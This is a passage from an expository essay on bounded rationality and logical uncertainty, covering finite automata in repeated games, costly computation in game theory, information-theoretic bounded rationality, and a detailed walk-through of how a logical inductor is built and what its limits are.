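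Neyman also covered machines large enough to count the rounds. According to *Computer Science and Game Theory*, if the number of states lies between n^(1/k) and n^k in a game of n rounds, then roughly speaking there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. For example, with k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, players with between 100 and 100 million states would have an equilibrium averaging above 2.5. In these equilibria the players make random moves for a while and must remember them, which uses up the states they would need for counting. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such elaborate patterns collapse if there is any noise. Halpern and Pass doubt that anything so complex explains why people cooperate.

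A price on memory can lead to a different result than a limit. Suppose each state in a machine reduces its player's payoff by 0.1, as it might in Rubinstein's model. Two tit-for-tat machines playing each other never use their second state, so either player could gain 0.1 by removing it, which leaves a machine that always cooperates. Mutual tit for tat is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the other player would do best to defect every time against the simpler machine.

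Halpern and Pass recover cooperation by charging instead for the memory needed to count rounds. Their machines receive the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory. They also assume that payoffs shrink by a factor δ each round, so defecting in the final round, N, gains only 2δ^N. If δ is 0.9, a memory charge of 0.7 deters this in a 10-round game, and a charge of about 0.01 is enough in a 50-round game. They suggest an experiment in which players see a counter of the rounds left. A change in behaviour would suggest that people find it a burden to keep track of the round.

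### Learning with a handful of states

Cover first posed the problem of testing hypotheses with a finite memory in 1968, according to *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022). Andrea Wilson used automata to study a single agent who must decide whether the world is good or bad. The agent gets one signal each round, and after each round there is a small probability that she must decide at once. With unlimited memory, she would count the signals of each kind. Wilson worked out the best automaton with N states for the case where the probability of having to decide is very small.

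It ignores every signal except the strongest kind for each of the two possibilities. Its states form a line from "almost certainly good" to "almost certainly bad", and it moves at most one step at a time. Once it reaches either end, it very rarely leaves.

Being stubborn at the ends helps because the agent spends less time in the middle, where she can only toss a coin. Suppose there are three states and each signal is right 60% of the time. The agent guesses "good" at one end and "bad" at the other. If she moves on every signal, she is right 63% of the time in the long run. If she leaves an end on only one in ten contrary signals, she is right 68% of the time. But if she never leaves an end, her first signal determines her guess from then on, and she is right only 60% of the time. So the best degree of stubbornness depends on how long the signals will continue. However long they continue,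 she can't be right more than about 69% of the time with three states, or about 84% with five.

This automaton shows biases that psychologists have observed in people. Suppose it has five states, numbered from 0 (good) to 4 (bad), and the world is bad. One agent starts in state 1 and another in state 2. Both see one good signal, which moves them to 0 and 1, and then three bad ones. The second agent ends in state 4. If the first has a one in ten chance of leaving state 0 on each bad signal, it has a 73% chance of still being there after all three. (*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* swaps the final verdicts in a similar example, apparently by mistake.) The two agents may therefore hold opposite views after seeing the same evidence, which psychologists call belief polarisation. First impressions also matter, because both agents would probably have ended up thinking the world bad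 if the three bad signals had come first.

An agent with M states can't avoid this by keeping several M-state automata and switching between them. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) notes that doing so takes more than M states.

A price on attention produces similar biases without any limit on memory. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011), an agent can read as many signals as she likes, but each one reduces her payoff. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, a correct verdict is worth 1 and each signal she reads subtracts 0.01. If she fixes the number of signals in advance, she should read 11, which makes her right 92% of the time, and ignore the rest. Both models predict that people will neglect later evidence, so observing this neglect doesn't tell us whether they are short of memory or saving effort.

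In Wilson's model the world never changes, but Halpern, Pass and Lior Seeman studied a model in which it switches between good and bad with a small probability each round. The agent chooses repeatedly between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that gains when the world is good and loses when it is bad, and she gets signals only when she takes the risky action. Rarely leaving the extreme memory states is now a mistake, because she has to notice when the world changes.

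They found a simple kind of automaton that does well, though they didn't find the best one. In state 0 it plays safe, but now and then it moves to state 1 to try the risky action. In every higher state it takes the risky action, moving up on strong good signals and down on strong bad ones. They tested it in a world that changed about once in 1,000 rounds, with a gain or loss of 1 and four kinds of signal. It averaged more than 0.15 per round with two states and more than 0.4 with five. An agent who always knew the state of the world would average 0.5, and one who chose at random would average 0. They also proved that the automaton's average approaches the informed agent's as the number of states grows, if the world changes rarely enough and the automaton explores at a suitable rate.

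The automaton also resembles the model that did best in a contest to predict people's choices in such situations. Both combine exploration, a tendency to repeat the last action and reliance on a few recent observations. The resemblance makes it plausible that people do something similar, but many mechanisms could produce the same choices.

### Guessing primes for two dollars

In Halpern and Pass's more general framework, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Each machine has a complexity on each input, which might reflect its running time, memory use or size. A player's utility depends on what everyone's machines do and on how complex they are. As in bounded optimality, the choice is between programs, but here other players are choosing programs too.

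Their first example has only one player. She gets a random odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. She wins $2 if she is right, loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and gets $1 if she declines. Under standard game theory, she should work out the answer, however long the number is.

Suppose the number is between 2^100 and 2^101. About 3% of the odd numbers in this range are prime, so saying "not prime" without checking loses her about $27 on average. A perfect test earns $2 minus its cost, so it is worth running only if it costs less than $1. For a test with cost c that is wrong with probability e, the condition is:

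2(1 − e) − 1,000e − c > 1

Even a free test has to be wrong less than once in 1,000 times. If every adequate test costs $2, as Halpern and Pass assume in one version, she should take the $1. (A computer can test a 100-bit number almost for free, so the example needs a player without one, or a much longer number.)

Once she has seen the number, the best program just prints the right answer, as with Goldbach's conjecture. So in this version she has to choose her program before she sees the number.

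With more than one player, there may be no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose we subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program that always plays the same move, and 2 for using one that randomises. If my opponent randomises evenly, every move does equally well against her, so I lose 1 less by always playing rock. She then does best by always playing paper, I switch to scissors, and so on. No pair of programs is an equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by changing.

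Rock-paper-scissors still has no exact equilibrium if the first 10,000 steps of computation are free. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can only produce probabilities of the form m/2^T, and none of these is exactly 1/3. But it can get extremely close. It might toss the coin twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, scissors on tails then heads, and start over on two tails. If it plays rock when it runs out of free tosses, an opponent gains almost nothing by exploiting the slight bias toward rock. So the players can still reach an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing programs.

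Halpern and Pass also proved that an exact equilibrium exists if players can randomise for free among a finite set of programs, there are finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can calculate the game's probabilities and payoffs. They consider it realistic that some games have no equilibrium, since champions at rock-paper-scissors evidently don't randomise evenly. That is a reasonable description of people, but a player can't get advice from a game that lacks even a usefully close approximate solution.

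The framework does better at explaining why people pay for help with computation. Suppose a valuable secret number is locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination tells the agent nothing about the secret, so by the usual calculation they are worthless. But they reduce the number of combinations she has to try from about a trillion to about a million, which makes them valuable if trying combinations has a cost.

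### Paying to depart from a habit

Halpern and Pass leave the cost of a program open. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use a single measure for every problem. Their agent starts with a default policy Q, which gives each option x a probability Q(x), and pays for moving away from it. She chooses new probabilities P(x) to maximise:

F = Σ P(x)·U(x) − (1/α)·Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x))

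The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far P is from Q, and 1/α is the price per unit of divergence. The solution is:

P(x) = Q(x)·e^(αU(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a version of the softmax rule, under which better options are more likely but not certain. As α grows, the agent comes to choose the best option every time. When α is 0, she sticks to her default.

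Suppose a commuter takes the motorway 90% of the time and the coast road 10% of the time. Today the coast road is worth 1 to her and the motorway 0.

| Price of divergence (1/α) | Chance of taking the coast road | Charge | Utility minus charge | Average number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.16 | 2.3 |
| 1/3 | 69% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 6.9 |
| 1/5 | 94% | 0.39 | 0.55 | 9.4 |
| 1/10 | 99.96% | 0.23 | 0.77 | 10.0 |

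The last column refers to a procedure that produces exactly these probabilities. The commuter draws a road at random from her default policy. She always accepts the coast road, and she accepts the motorway with probability e^(−α), which is 37% in the first row and 5% in the second. If she rejects a road, she draws again. Ortega and colleagues describe this as a form of satisficing. The number of draws depends on how common good options are under the default policy, not on how many options there are. In a simulation with a million options, the agent needed to inspect only a small fraction of them.

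They use this picture to avoid the regress of thinking about how long to think. Their agent searches until its resources run out, without weighing the cost of each plan. According to *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), the interrupted search looks to an outside observer as if it were maximising F. This stops the regress but gives the agent no advice about when to stop searching.

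Divergence is a doubtful measure of computation. Even in Ortega and colleagues' own model of search, the penalty for finding a target is proportional to the logarithm of the average number of draws. A target that makes up one option in 1,000 takes 100 times as many draws as one that makes up one in 10, but the penalty is only three times as high. Ortega and colleagues chose the logarithm so that the penalties for successive stages of a search add up. That property is sensible for information, but it isn't a reason to expect the penalty to track running time.

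The gap between information cost and computing work is wider for digits of pi. Going from an even chance of saying "0" or "1" to certainty in the right answer has a divergence of one bit, whether the digit is the tenth or the 10^100th. To reflect the difference in work, we would need a different α for each digit, so we would already have to know how hard each one is to compute. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the exact relationship between their information costs and computing time or memory. Their theory fits best where the effort consists of sampling from a large, unstructured set of options.

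### Is an unfinished calculation a coin toss?

Andrew Critch and David Krueger argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that many models of limited reasoners treat uncertainty as randomness. A program's code and input determine its output, but these models represent the output as a chance event until the program finishes. Russell and Wefald acknowledged in 1991 that their own work treated computations as "stochastic experiments, even when their outcomes are completely deterministic", and that their results therefore had only a heuristic basis.

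The confusion could cost a player money in the prime game. Suppose she has a free deterministic test that is wrong for about one number in 100. If she relies on it, she loses about $8 per game. If she treats its output as random, she may run it twice on the same number and conclude that two matching answers are wrong only about once in 10,000 times, which would make the game well worth playing. But the second run always repeats the first, so she still loses about $8 per game. Her reasoning would be correct for a randomised test whose errors on separate runs are independent.

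Halpern and Pass have a good reply to this version of the objection. In their single-agent model, a "state of nature" can settle what each program outputs and how long it takes, and the agent assigns probabilities to these states. Within one state, running a program twice gives the same output twice, so she need not make the mistake. Her probabilities describe her beliefs about a fixed fact, just as we can give probability 1/2 to heads when a coin has already landed under a cup. Halpern and Pass deliberately include some mathematically impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime, because a limited agent may not be able to rule them out.

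The objection also doesn't apply equally to all the models. Neyman's automata have no credences, and the signals in Wilson's model really are random.

But allowing impossible states leaves the agent's probabilities almost unconstrained. An odd number above 1 is prime exactly when no smaller number above 1 divides it. An agent who hasn't made this connection could give probability 0.03 to the number being prime and 0.5 to its having no such divisor, without breaking any rule of the model. Good's repair had the same weakness, since it permitted a credence of 9/10 in a digit of pi. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that working out the probabilities also takes computation, and that they don't count it against the agent. If they did, they would have to define an optimal decision for an agent who hasn't yet worked out her probabilities. Their framework can use a limited reasoner's credences about unfinished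 computations, but it needs another theory to supply them.

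## What is a logical inductor and how is one built?

Logical induction supplies the credences that Halpern and Pass's agent needs but has no way to work out. It keeps the Dutch book argument but restricts it to bets that a bookmaker with limited computing power could find.

Philosophers had wanted a weaker Dutch book condition for decades. Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly more realistic personal probability* started from Savage's problem of betting on a remote digit of pi. Hacking proposed that a sure loss should count against a person only if she could tell from what she knows that the loss was sure.

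*Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (Eells, 1990) takes up the puzzle about Mercury's anomalous orbit. On the standard Bayesian account, evidence E confirms a theory T for a person if Pr(T | E) > Pr(T), where Pr(T | E) is her credence in T conditional on E. Once she is certain of E, the two are equal, so E can no longer confirm anything. One natural reply is that astronomers learned that general relativity implies the anomaly, which is a logical discovery that a logically omniscient reasoner can't make.

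Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells with the observation that the usual Dutch book condition is implausibly strong, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can guarantee a profit. Eells called for a weaker condition, an idea that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe as the cornerstone of their framework in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They weaken the condition by limiting the bookmaker's computing power rather than by considering what the reasoner knows.

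The difference matters for digits of pi. Suppose a reasoner gives credence 9/10 to each remote digit being a 7. If she hasn't computed any of them, a condition based on her knowledge gives little reason to fault her. But a bookmaker who hasn't computed them either can sell her, for 90 cents per digit, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If about a tenth of them are 7s, as seems to be the case, he gains 80 cents per ticket on average. A credence of 1/10 gives him no such opportunity unless he can predict the digits.

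### Prices, proofs and worlds

In this framework, a market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. Each list gives every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, a price between 0 and 1, which is the reasoner's credence in that sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at the listed prices.

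Garrabrant and colleagues picture someone filling in a huge spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. The spreadsheet separates what she believes from what she could work out. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum.

The reasoner learns from a deductive process, a computable list of sentences established as true that grows day by day. It could be a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The standard example is a program whose list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A good reasoner should give such theorems high prices long before they appear on the list.

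The framework uses worlds to value shares in sentences that are still undecided. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if its assignments follow the logical rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, "A and B" must be true exactly when A and B are both true.

Let S be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" and O be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd". A propositionally consistent world can't make both S and "not S" true. But it can make S true and O false, even though 7 is odd, because the form of the two sentences doesn't rule this out. The deductive process excludes such worlds when it lists "if S, then O".

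Propositional consistency is a weak requirement, but a limited reasoner can check it. A computer can use a truth table to check whether a finite set of sentences is consistent with the finite list for the day, whereas no program can tell in general whether a sentence contradicts the axioms of arithmetic. We call a world plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence on that day's list true. As the list grows, fewer worlds remain plausible.

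### Traders

A trading strategy for day n specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. These numbers can depend on all the prices so far, including those of day n. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The trader is efficiently computable if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so the computation can take longer on later days.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader that knows basic arithmetic and doubts that the market should be so confident of Goldbach's conjecture:

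| Sentence | Price | Order | Value if Goldbach is true | Value if Goldbach is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | buy 4 | $4 | $4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | sell 3 | $0 | $0 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | sell 1 | −$1 | $0 |
| Total | cost $2.47 | | $3 | $4 |

If the deductive process has already listed "1 + 1 = 2", the trader gains either 53 cents or $1.53, so it can't lose even if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

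A trader can also profit without any knowledge of mathematics. Another example trader compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of its double negation, "not not φ". It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares of each equal to the difference in price. Suppose φ costs $0.40 and "not not φ" costs $0.55. The trader buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of "not not φ" for 8.25 cents. Every propositionally consistent world gives the two sentences the same truth value, so whatever the trader collects on one it owes on the other. It keeps the 2.25 cents without risk, and gains the same amount again each day if the prices don't change.

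The market can stop this by bringing the prices together, but it must do so quickly. If the gap on day n is 1/n, the trader gains 1/n² that day, which adds up to less than $1.65 however long it trades. But another trader can multiply each order by n. It then gains 1/n on day n, and these gains eventually exceed any fixed sum, although they take over 12,000 days to reach $10. Other traders can multiply by n², n³ and so on. To limit all these traders' gains, the gap must eventually shrink faster than any power of 1/n.

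### When does a trader exploit the market?

A trader's net worth in a world W after day n is

net worth = Σ (shares bought) × (value of a share in W − price paid)

where the sum covers every sentence and every day up to n, and selling counts as buying a negative number of shares. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

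Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 10, then after nine days the trader is down $4.50 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 those worlds stop being plausible, so the trader is up $5 in every world that is still plausible, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. The trader exploits the market because its possible losses never exceed $4.50 while its gains grow without limit.

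The lower limit excludes traders that take ever larger risks. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000. If each purchase puts more money at risk than the trader has made so far, its possible losses grow without limit, and it doesn't count as exploiting the market even if it profits every time.

The definition uses plausible worlds instead of actual payouts because shares in some sentences never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" without proving either φ or ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, which costs $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10 in every one. The trader has gained at least $5, even though the deductive process will never settle which sentence is true.

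A logical inductor is any sequence of credences that meets the logical induction criterion. The criterion requires that, when the credences are treated as market prices, no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A logical inductor can still lose money. It may price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a thousand days, as long as it corrects the price afterwards, and on any particular day it may be open to a Dutch book. The criterion has to allow such losses because, for every digit of pi, some efficient trader has the right answer written into its code, just as one of the two one-line programs for Goldbach's conjecture prints the right answer. If no efficient trader could ever make a profit, the reasoner would have to price every digit correctly from the first day, which again requires logical omniscience. A trader with only one fact in its code can exploit the market only if the market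 keeps mispricing that fact. To exploit a market that eventually corrects each mistake, a trader needs a method that keeps finding new ones.

### A sentence about its own price

Traders can respond to prices that their own orders affect. To avoid a vicious circle, Garrabrant and colleagues require each order to vary continuously with the prices, so that a small enough change in price causes only a small change in the order.

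Without this rule, some sentences would have no workable price. A standard technique from Gödel's work lets us write a sentence χ that means "my price today is below 0.5". If the price is 0.49, χ is true and a share is worth $1, but if the price is 0.50, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. Suppose a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. It trades at every price and gains at least 50 cents a day.

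A continuous trader can't switch so abruptly. It might buy one share at 0.49 or below, half a share at 0.495 and none at 0.50, then start selling as the price rises further. Because it doesn't trade at 0.50, that price is stable. χ is false at that price, so a trader would gain 50 cents by selling a share. But a continuous trader that sells a full share at exactly 0.50 must also sell almost a full share at very slightly lower prices, where χ is true and it loses about 50 cents per share.

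Arthur's bar has a similar circularity, since a forecast that everyone shares can't come true there. But if attendance fell steadily from 100 to 0 as the shared forecast rose from 50 to 70, a forecast of about 58 would come true.

The rule restricts traders only slightly. Each order must come from a formula that uses only prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by less than 1. An order built this way can't jump suddenly as prices change, but it can change as steeply as the trader wants, and the trader can make it steeper every day. In effect, a trader sees prices with high but finite precision. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that any market with accurate beliefs about its own prices needs a restriction of this kind. They also suggest alternatives, such as showing traders only random true-or-false samples, with probabilities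 set by the prices.

### MarketMaker: prices that leave nothing to gain

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. The first of their algorithm's three parts, MarketMaker, takes a single trading strategy and finds prices at which that strategy can gain almost nothing.

The argument uses a rule for adjusting prices:

adjusted price = price + number of shares the strategy buys at that price

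If the result is below 0, the rule uses 0, and if it is above 1, the rule uses 1. Adding shares to prices is odd, as Garrabrant and colleagues remark, but it works. At prices that the rule leaves unchanged, the strategy only buys shares at $1 and only sells them at $0. It can't gain by paying $1 for a share that is worth at most $1, or by giving a share away, so it can't gain in any world.

For example, a strategy that buys 0.6 − p shares at price p (and sells when p is above 0.6) stops trading when the price reaches 0.6. A strategy that buys 0.3 shares at any price pushes the price up to 1 and keeps buying there, but gains nothing.

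Such prices always exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, any continuous rule that takes each point of a finite-dimensional solid cube to a point of the same cube leaves at least one point where it is. Here the cube has one dimension for each sentence that the strategy trades, and the rule is continuous because the strategy is.

The theorem doesn't provide a quick way to find the prices. Applying the rule repeatedly can fail, as it does for the trader that compares φ with "not not φ". If φ is priced at 0.40 and "not not φ" at 0.55, the trader buys 0.15 of φ and sells 0.15 of "not not φ", so the adjusted prices are 0.55 and 0.40. The next adjustment swaps them back, and the prices keep alternating forever. But the trader makes no trades when the two prices are equal, such as 0.475 for both.

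MarketMaker therefore searches by brute force. It tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the strategy can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which is 50 cents on day 1 and about a tenth of a cent on day 10. The search allows this tolerance because the exact prices may not be fractions. For each candidate list, MarketMaker checks every combination of true and false for the sentences that the strategy trades. There are finitely many combinations, so each check ends, and the fixed-point theorem guarantees that the search also ends.

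The check covers even worlds that contradict known theorems. MarketMaker does not use the deductive process, so proofs must affect the prices in some other way.

### Budgeter: losses with a limit

That happens through the second part of the algorithm, Budgeter, which keeps a trader from losing more than a fixed sum of b dollars. It takes the trader's order for the day and multiplies it by

the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, today's loss ÷ money left)

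"Money left" in a given world is the budget b plus the trader's net worth so far in that world, so past winnings allow larger trades. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is already $3 down in some plausible world, and today's order could lose another $4 there. The trader has $2 left in that world, so Budgeter halves the order. If no order would take the trader past its limit, Budgeter changes nothing.

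Budgeter also stops a trader permanently once its original orders would have lost b dollars or more in some world that was plausible at the time. In the example, the original orders would have lost $7, so the halved trade is the trader's last. This rule can stop a trader that is right, because the world in which it lost the money may turn out to contradict a theorem. The trader that bought "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents a day was down $4.50 before the proof appeared. With a budget of $4, it would have been stopped two days too soon, but with $5 it would have gone on to make unlimited gains.

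### TradingFirm: every trader at once

Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a good trader needs, so the third part of the algorithm, TradingFirm, makes a copy of every efficient trader for each whole-dollar budget and combines the copies into a single trader.

Building a logical inductor requires a list of all the efficient traders. No program can reliably determine whether another program always finishes in polynomial time. But we can pair every program with every polynomial and stop the program on day n if it exceeds the polynomial's step limit for that day. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, it doesn't trade that day. Every pair then defines an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears on the list.

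The k-th trader on the list joins the firm on day k. Its copy with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the third trader's copy with a budget of $5 has a weight of 1/256. If that copy orders 256 shares, the firm orders one share on its behalf. These weights limit the firm's total loss to $2, even if every copy loses its whole budget:

Σ 2^(−k−b) × b = 2, over all k and b from 1 upwards

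Although there are infinitely many budgets, the firm has only a finite amount of work to do each day. On any day, a trader's copies with large enough budgets all place the same order, because none of them could have lost that much yet. The firm can add up their weights and treat them as a single copy.

The algorithm then joins the parts in a recursion:

today's prices = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(earlier prices), earlier prices)

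Each day, TradingFirm uses the earlier prices to work out how much each copy has left to spend, then combines the copies' orders into one strategy, a formula with that day's prices as unknowns. MarketMaker then finds prices that leave the strategy almost nothing to gain and adds them to the record TradingFirm will use the next day.

A firm with only two traders shows how a proof changes a price. The deductive process has just listed a sentence, and two traders, each with a budget of $1, start to trade it. At price p, the believer buys 1 − p shares and the doubter sells p shares. The believer has twice the doubter's weight, so their orders cancel when 2(1 − p) = p, which gives a price of 2/3. The sentence is true in every plausible world, so the doubter loses 2/9 of a dollar a day. After four days it has only 1/9 of a dollar left, and Budgeter cuts its fifth order. The orders now cancel at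 a price of about 0.76. On the sixth day the doubter can't trade at all, and the price goes to 1.

A proof affects prices by ruling out worlds, which changes how much each trader can afford to lose. Traders can also run the deductive process themselves, as far as their time allows, and bet on the sentences it has listed.

### Why no efficient trader exploits the result

The proof is short once the parts are in place:

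1. Suppose some efficient trader exploits the market. It appears somewhere on TradingFirm's list, say in position k.
2. The firm ignores what this trader does before day k. Those few days change its net worth by a limited amount, so the trader still exploits the market without them.
3. Its possible losses have a limit, so they always stay below some whole number of dollars, b. Budgeter never changes the orders of the copy with budget b, so this copy exploits the market too.
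4. The firm includes this copy with weight 2^(−k−b), and all the other copies together can lose it at most $2. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain, minus $2, is still unlimited. So the firm as a whole exploits the market.
5. But MarketMaker chose each day's prices so that the firm could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. These amounts add up to less than $1, however many days pass.
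6. The firm therefore doesn't exploit the market, which contradicts step 4. So no efficient trader exploits it.

The proof uses very little about what efficient traders are like. It needs a computable list of them, continuous orders and a deductive process that a computer can run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the same method works for traders with only n² steps, or with a number of steps proportional to n. The resulting market would take less computation to run but would catch fewer patterns. (Even so, the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.)

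The argument also gives a numerical limit. The firm's net worth stays below $1, and it is at least 2^(−k−b) times the copy's net worth, minus $2. So a trader in position k that never risks as much as b dollars can gain less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after it joins. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is about $100 million. The guarantee holds, but it lets the market make enormous mistakes before it has to improve, and it depends on the arbitrary order in which the traders are listed.

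### Experts that find faults

The weights in TradingFirm resemble those in a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor combines the forecasts of many experts, one for each computable hypothesis about what it will observe. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The combined forecast is a weighted average:

P(next) = w₁·P₁(next) + w₂·P₂(next) + …

After each observation, Bayes' theorem multiplies an expert's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add to 1. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. The combined forecast is 0.5. If it rains, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and if they make the same forecasts the next day, the combined forecast is 0.68.

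Solomonoff's predictor does as well as any computable predictor to within a bounded total error, but no computer can run it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as a similar approach to logical uncertainty. They also compare it with an earlier method by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock that used a market to learn to bet on events, an idea they extend to every sentence of a formal language.

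The main difference is that Solomonoff's experts must each predict everything the predictor observes, while a trader only has to find something wrong with the prices that all the traders have jointly produced. If a sentence and its negation each cost 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of both for 60 cents and be sure of getting $1, without knowing whether the sentence is true or even what it means.

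This lets the market combine traders that each use very little information. One trader might use only the rule that the prices of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and another might use only how often a digit of pi is a 7. Neither could forecast arithmetic as a whole, but both can improve the prices. The market can respect a thousand logical patterns at once without any single trader that covers all of them.

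The algorithm starts with just as little knowledge. If the deductive process numbers the basic sentences, the algorithm receives only statements such as "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true" from it. The algorithm has no separate rules about addition or prime numbers, and learns about them only from traders whose bets consistently make money.

Solomonoff's method has the advantage that Bayes' theorem shows exactly how each observation changes each weight. A logical inductor instead finds each new price through a search that takes account of every trader in the firm. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this way of updating isn't very transparent, and that someone might still find clearer principles for it. The criterion also doesn't settle how much Zhang's result should raise a credence in the twin prime conjecture. A logical inductor can have any prices on a finite number of days,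 so two inductors could respond quite differently to the same proof.

The framework can also be applied outside mathematics. The basic sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam picture, and the "deductive process" could list what the camera has recorded so far. One market could then contain sentences about the camera and sentences about arithmetic, and a trader could bet on connections between them. Garrabrant and colleagues left the details to later work.

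## What does logical induction leave out about time and computing power?

The traders in a logical induction market have to work out their orders in polynomial time, but the logical inductor only has to finish each day's price list eventually. A "day" counts how many lists it has produced, so computing the prices for day 20 could take longer than the age of the universe.

### A market slower than its traders

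The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published could easily take impractically long to find a single day's prices. Its MarketMaker step tries one list of prices after another. If the day's orders involve 20 sentences and prices are in whole cents, there are about 10^40 possible lists, and MarketMaker may have to check about a million combinations of true and false for each one. At 10^18 checks a second, going through every list would take more than ten billion times the age of the universe. Orders that change steeply with the price can require much finer prices than whole cents. Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

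A better search would help, but no logical inductor for arithmetic can be as fast as its traders. If a program could compute its prices for day n in polynomial time, a trader could run that program before placing its order and learn that day's price for the sentence "this sentence's price today is below 0.5". The trader would buy a share if the price was below 0.5 and sell one otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents either way.

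The rule that orders must vary continuously with prices doesn't prevent this, because the trader's order is a fixed number worked out beforehand that doesn't depend on prices. If the trader waits for the deductive process to decide one bet before making the next, it is never down more than 50 cents and its gains grow without limit. It therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor must take more than polynomial time. Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar limit for their agents, which can't run within the time bound of the methods they compete with.

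Logical induction therefore describes what a large machine should believe if smaller machines are not to profit from its mistakes. The large machine is a limited reasoner only in the sense that it isn't logically omniscient and has to learn theorems over time. Someone with a small machine and ten hours to use it can't work out from the theory what to believe.

### No timetable for learning

A logical inductor's price for every theorem approaches $1. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in the theorem at a discount after the deductive process had listed it, without any risk. A user might at least want a program that takes a theorem and a margin of error and computes a day after which the theorem's price always stays within that margin of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every theorem of arithmetic.

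Their proof uses the fact that a logical inductor's price for a sentence can approach $1 only if the axioms prove the sentence. Otherwise a trader could sell one share when the price passes 50 cents, another when it passes 75 cents, another when it passes 87.5 cents, and so on. It would risk 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, never more than $1 in total. In the worlds where the sentence is false, it would gain at least 50 cents on every sale.

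Suppose, then, that a program could compute a timetable f(φ, ε), where φ is the sentence and ε the margin. We could use it as follows:

1. Take any sentence φ and run two searches side by side.
2. In the first search, look for a proof of φ.
3. In the second, look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is still 1 − 1/b or less.
4. If φ is a theorem, the first search ends. The second never does, because the timetable is correct for theorems.
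5. If φ is not a theorem, the first search never ends. But its price can't get closer and closer to $1, so for some b it stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on, and the second search ends.
6. Whichever search ends tells us whether φ is a theorem.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every sentence of arithmetic. So no program can compute such a timetable, even one that allows extremely long delays.

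This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it also applies to much simpler reasoners. One such reasoner gives every sentence a credence of 0 until a proof appears, then switches to 1. Nobody could compute a timetable for that reasoner either, because no program can work out from a theorem alone how long its shortest proof might be. The limit comes from arithmetic and applies to any reasoner that ends up certain of exactly the theorems.

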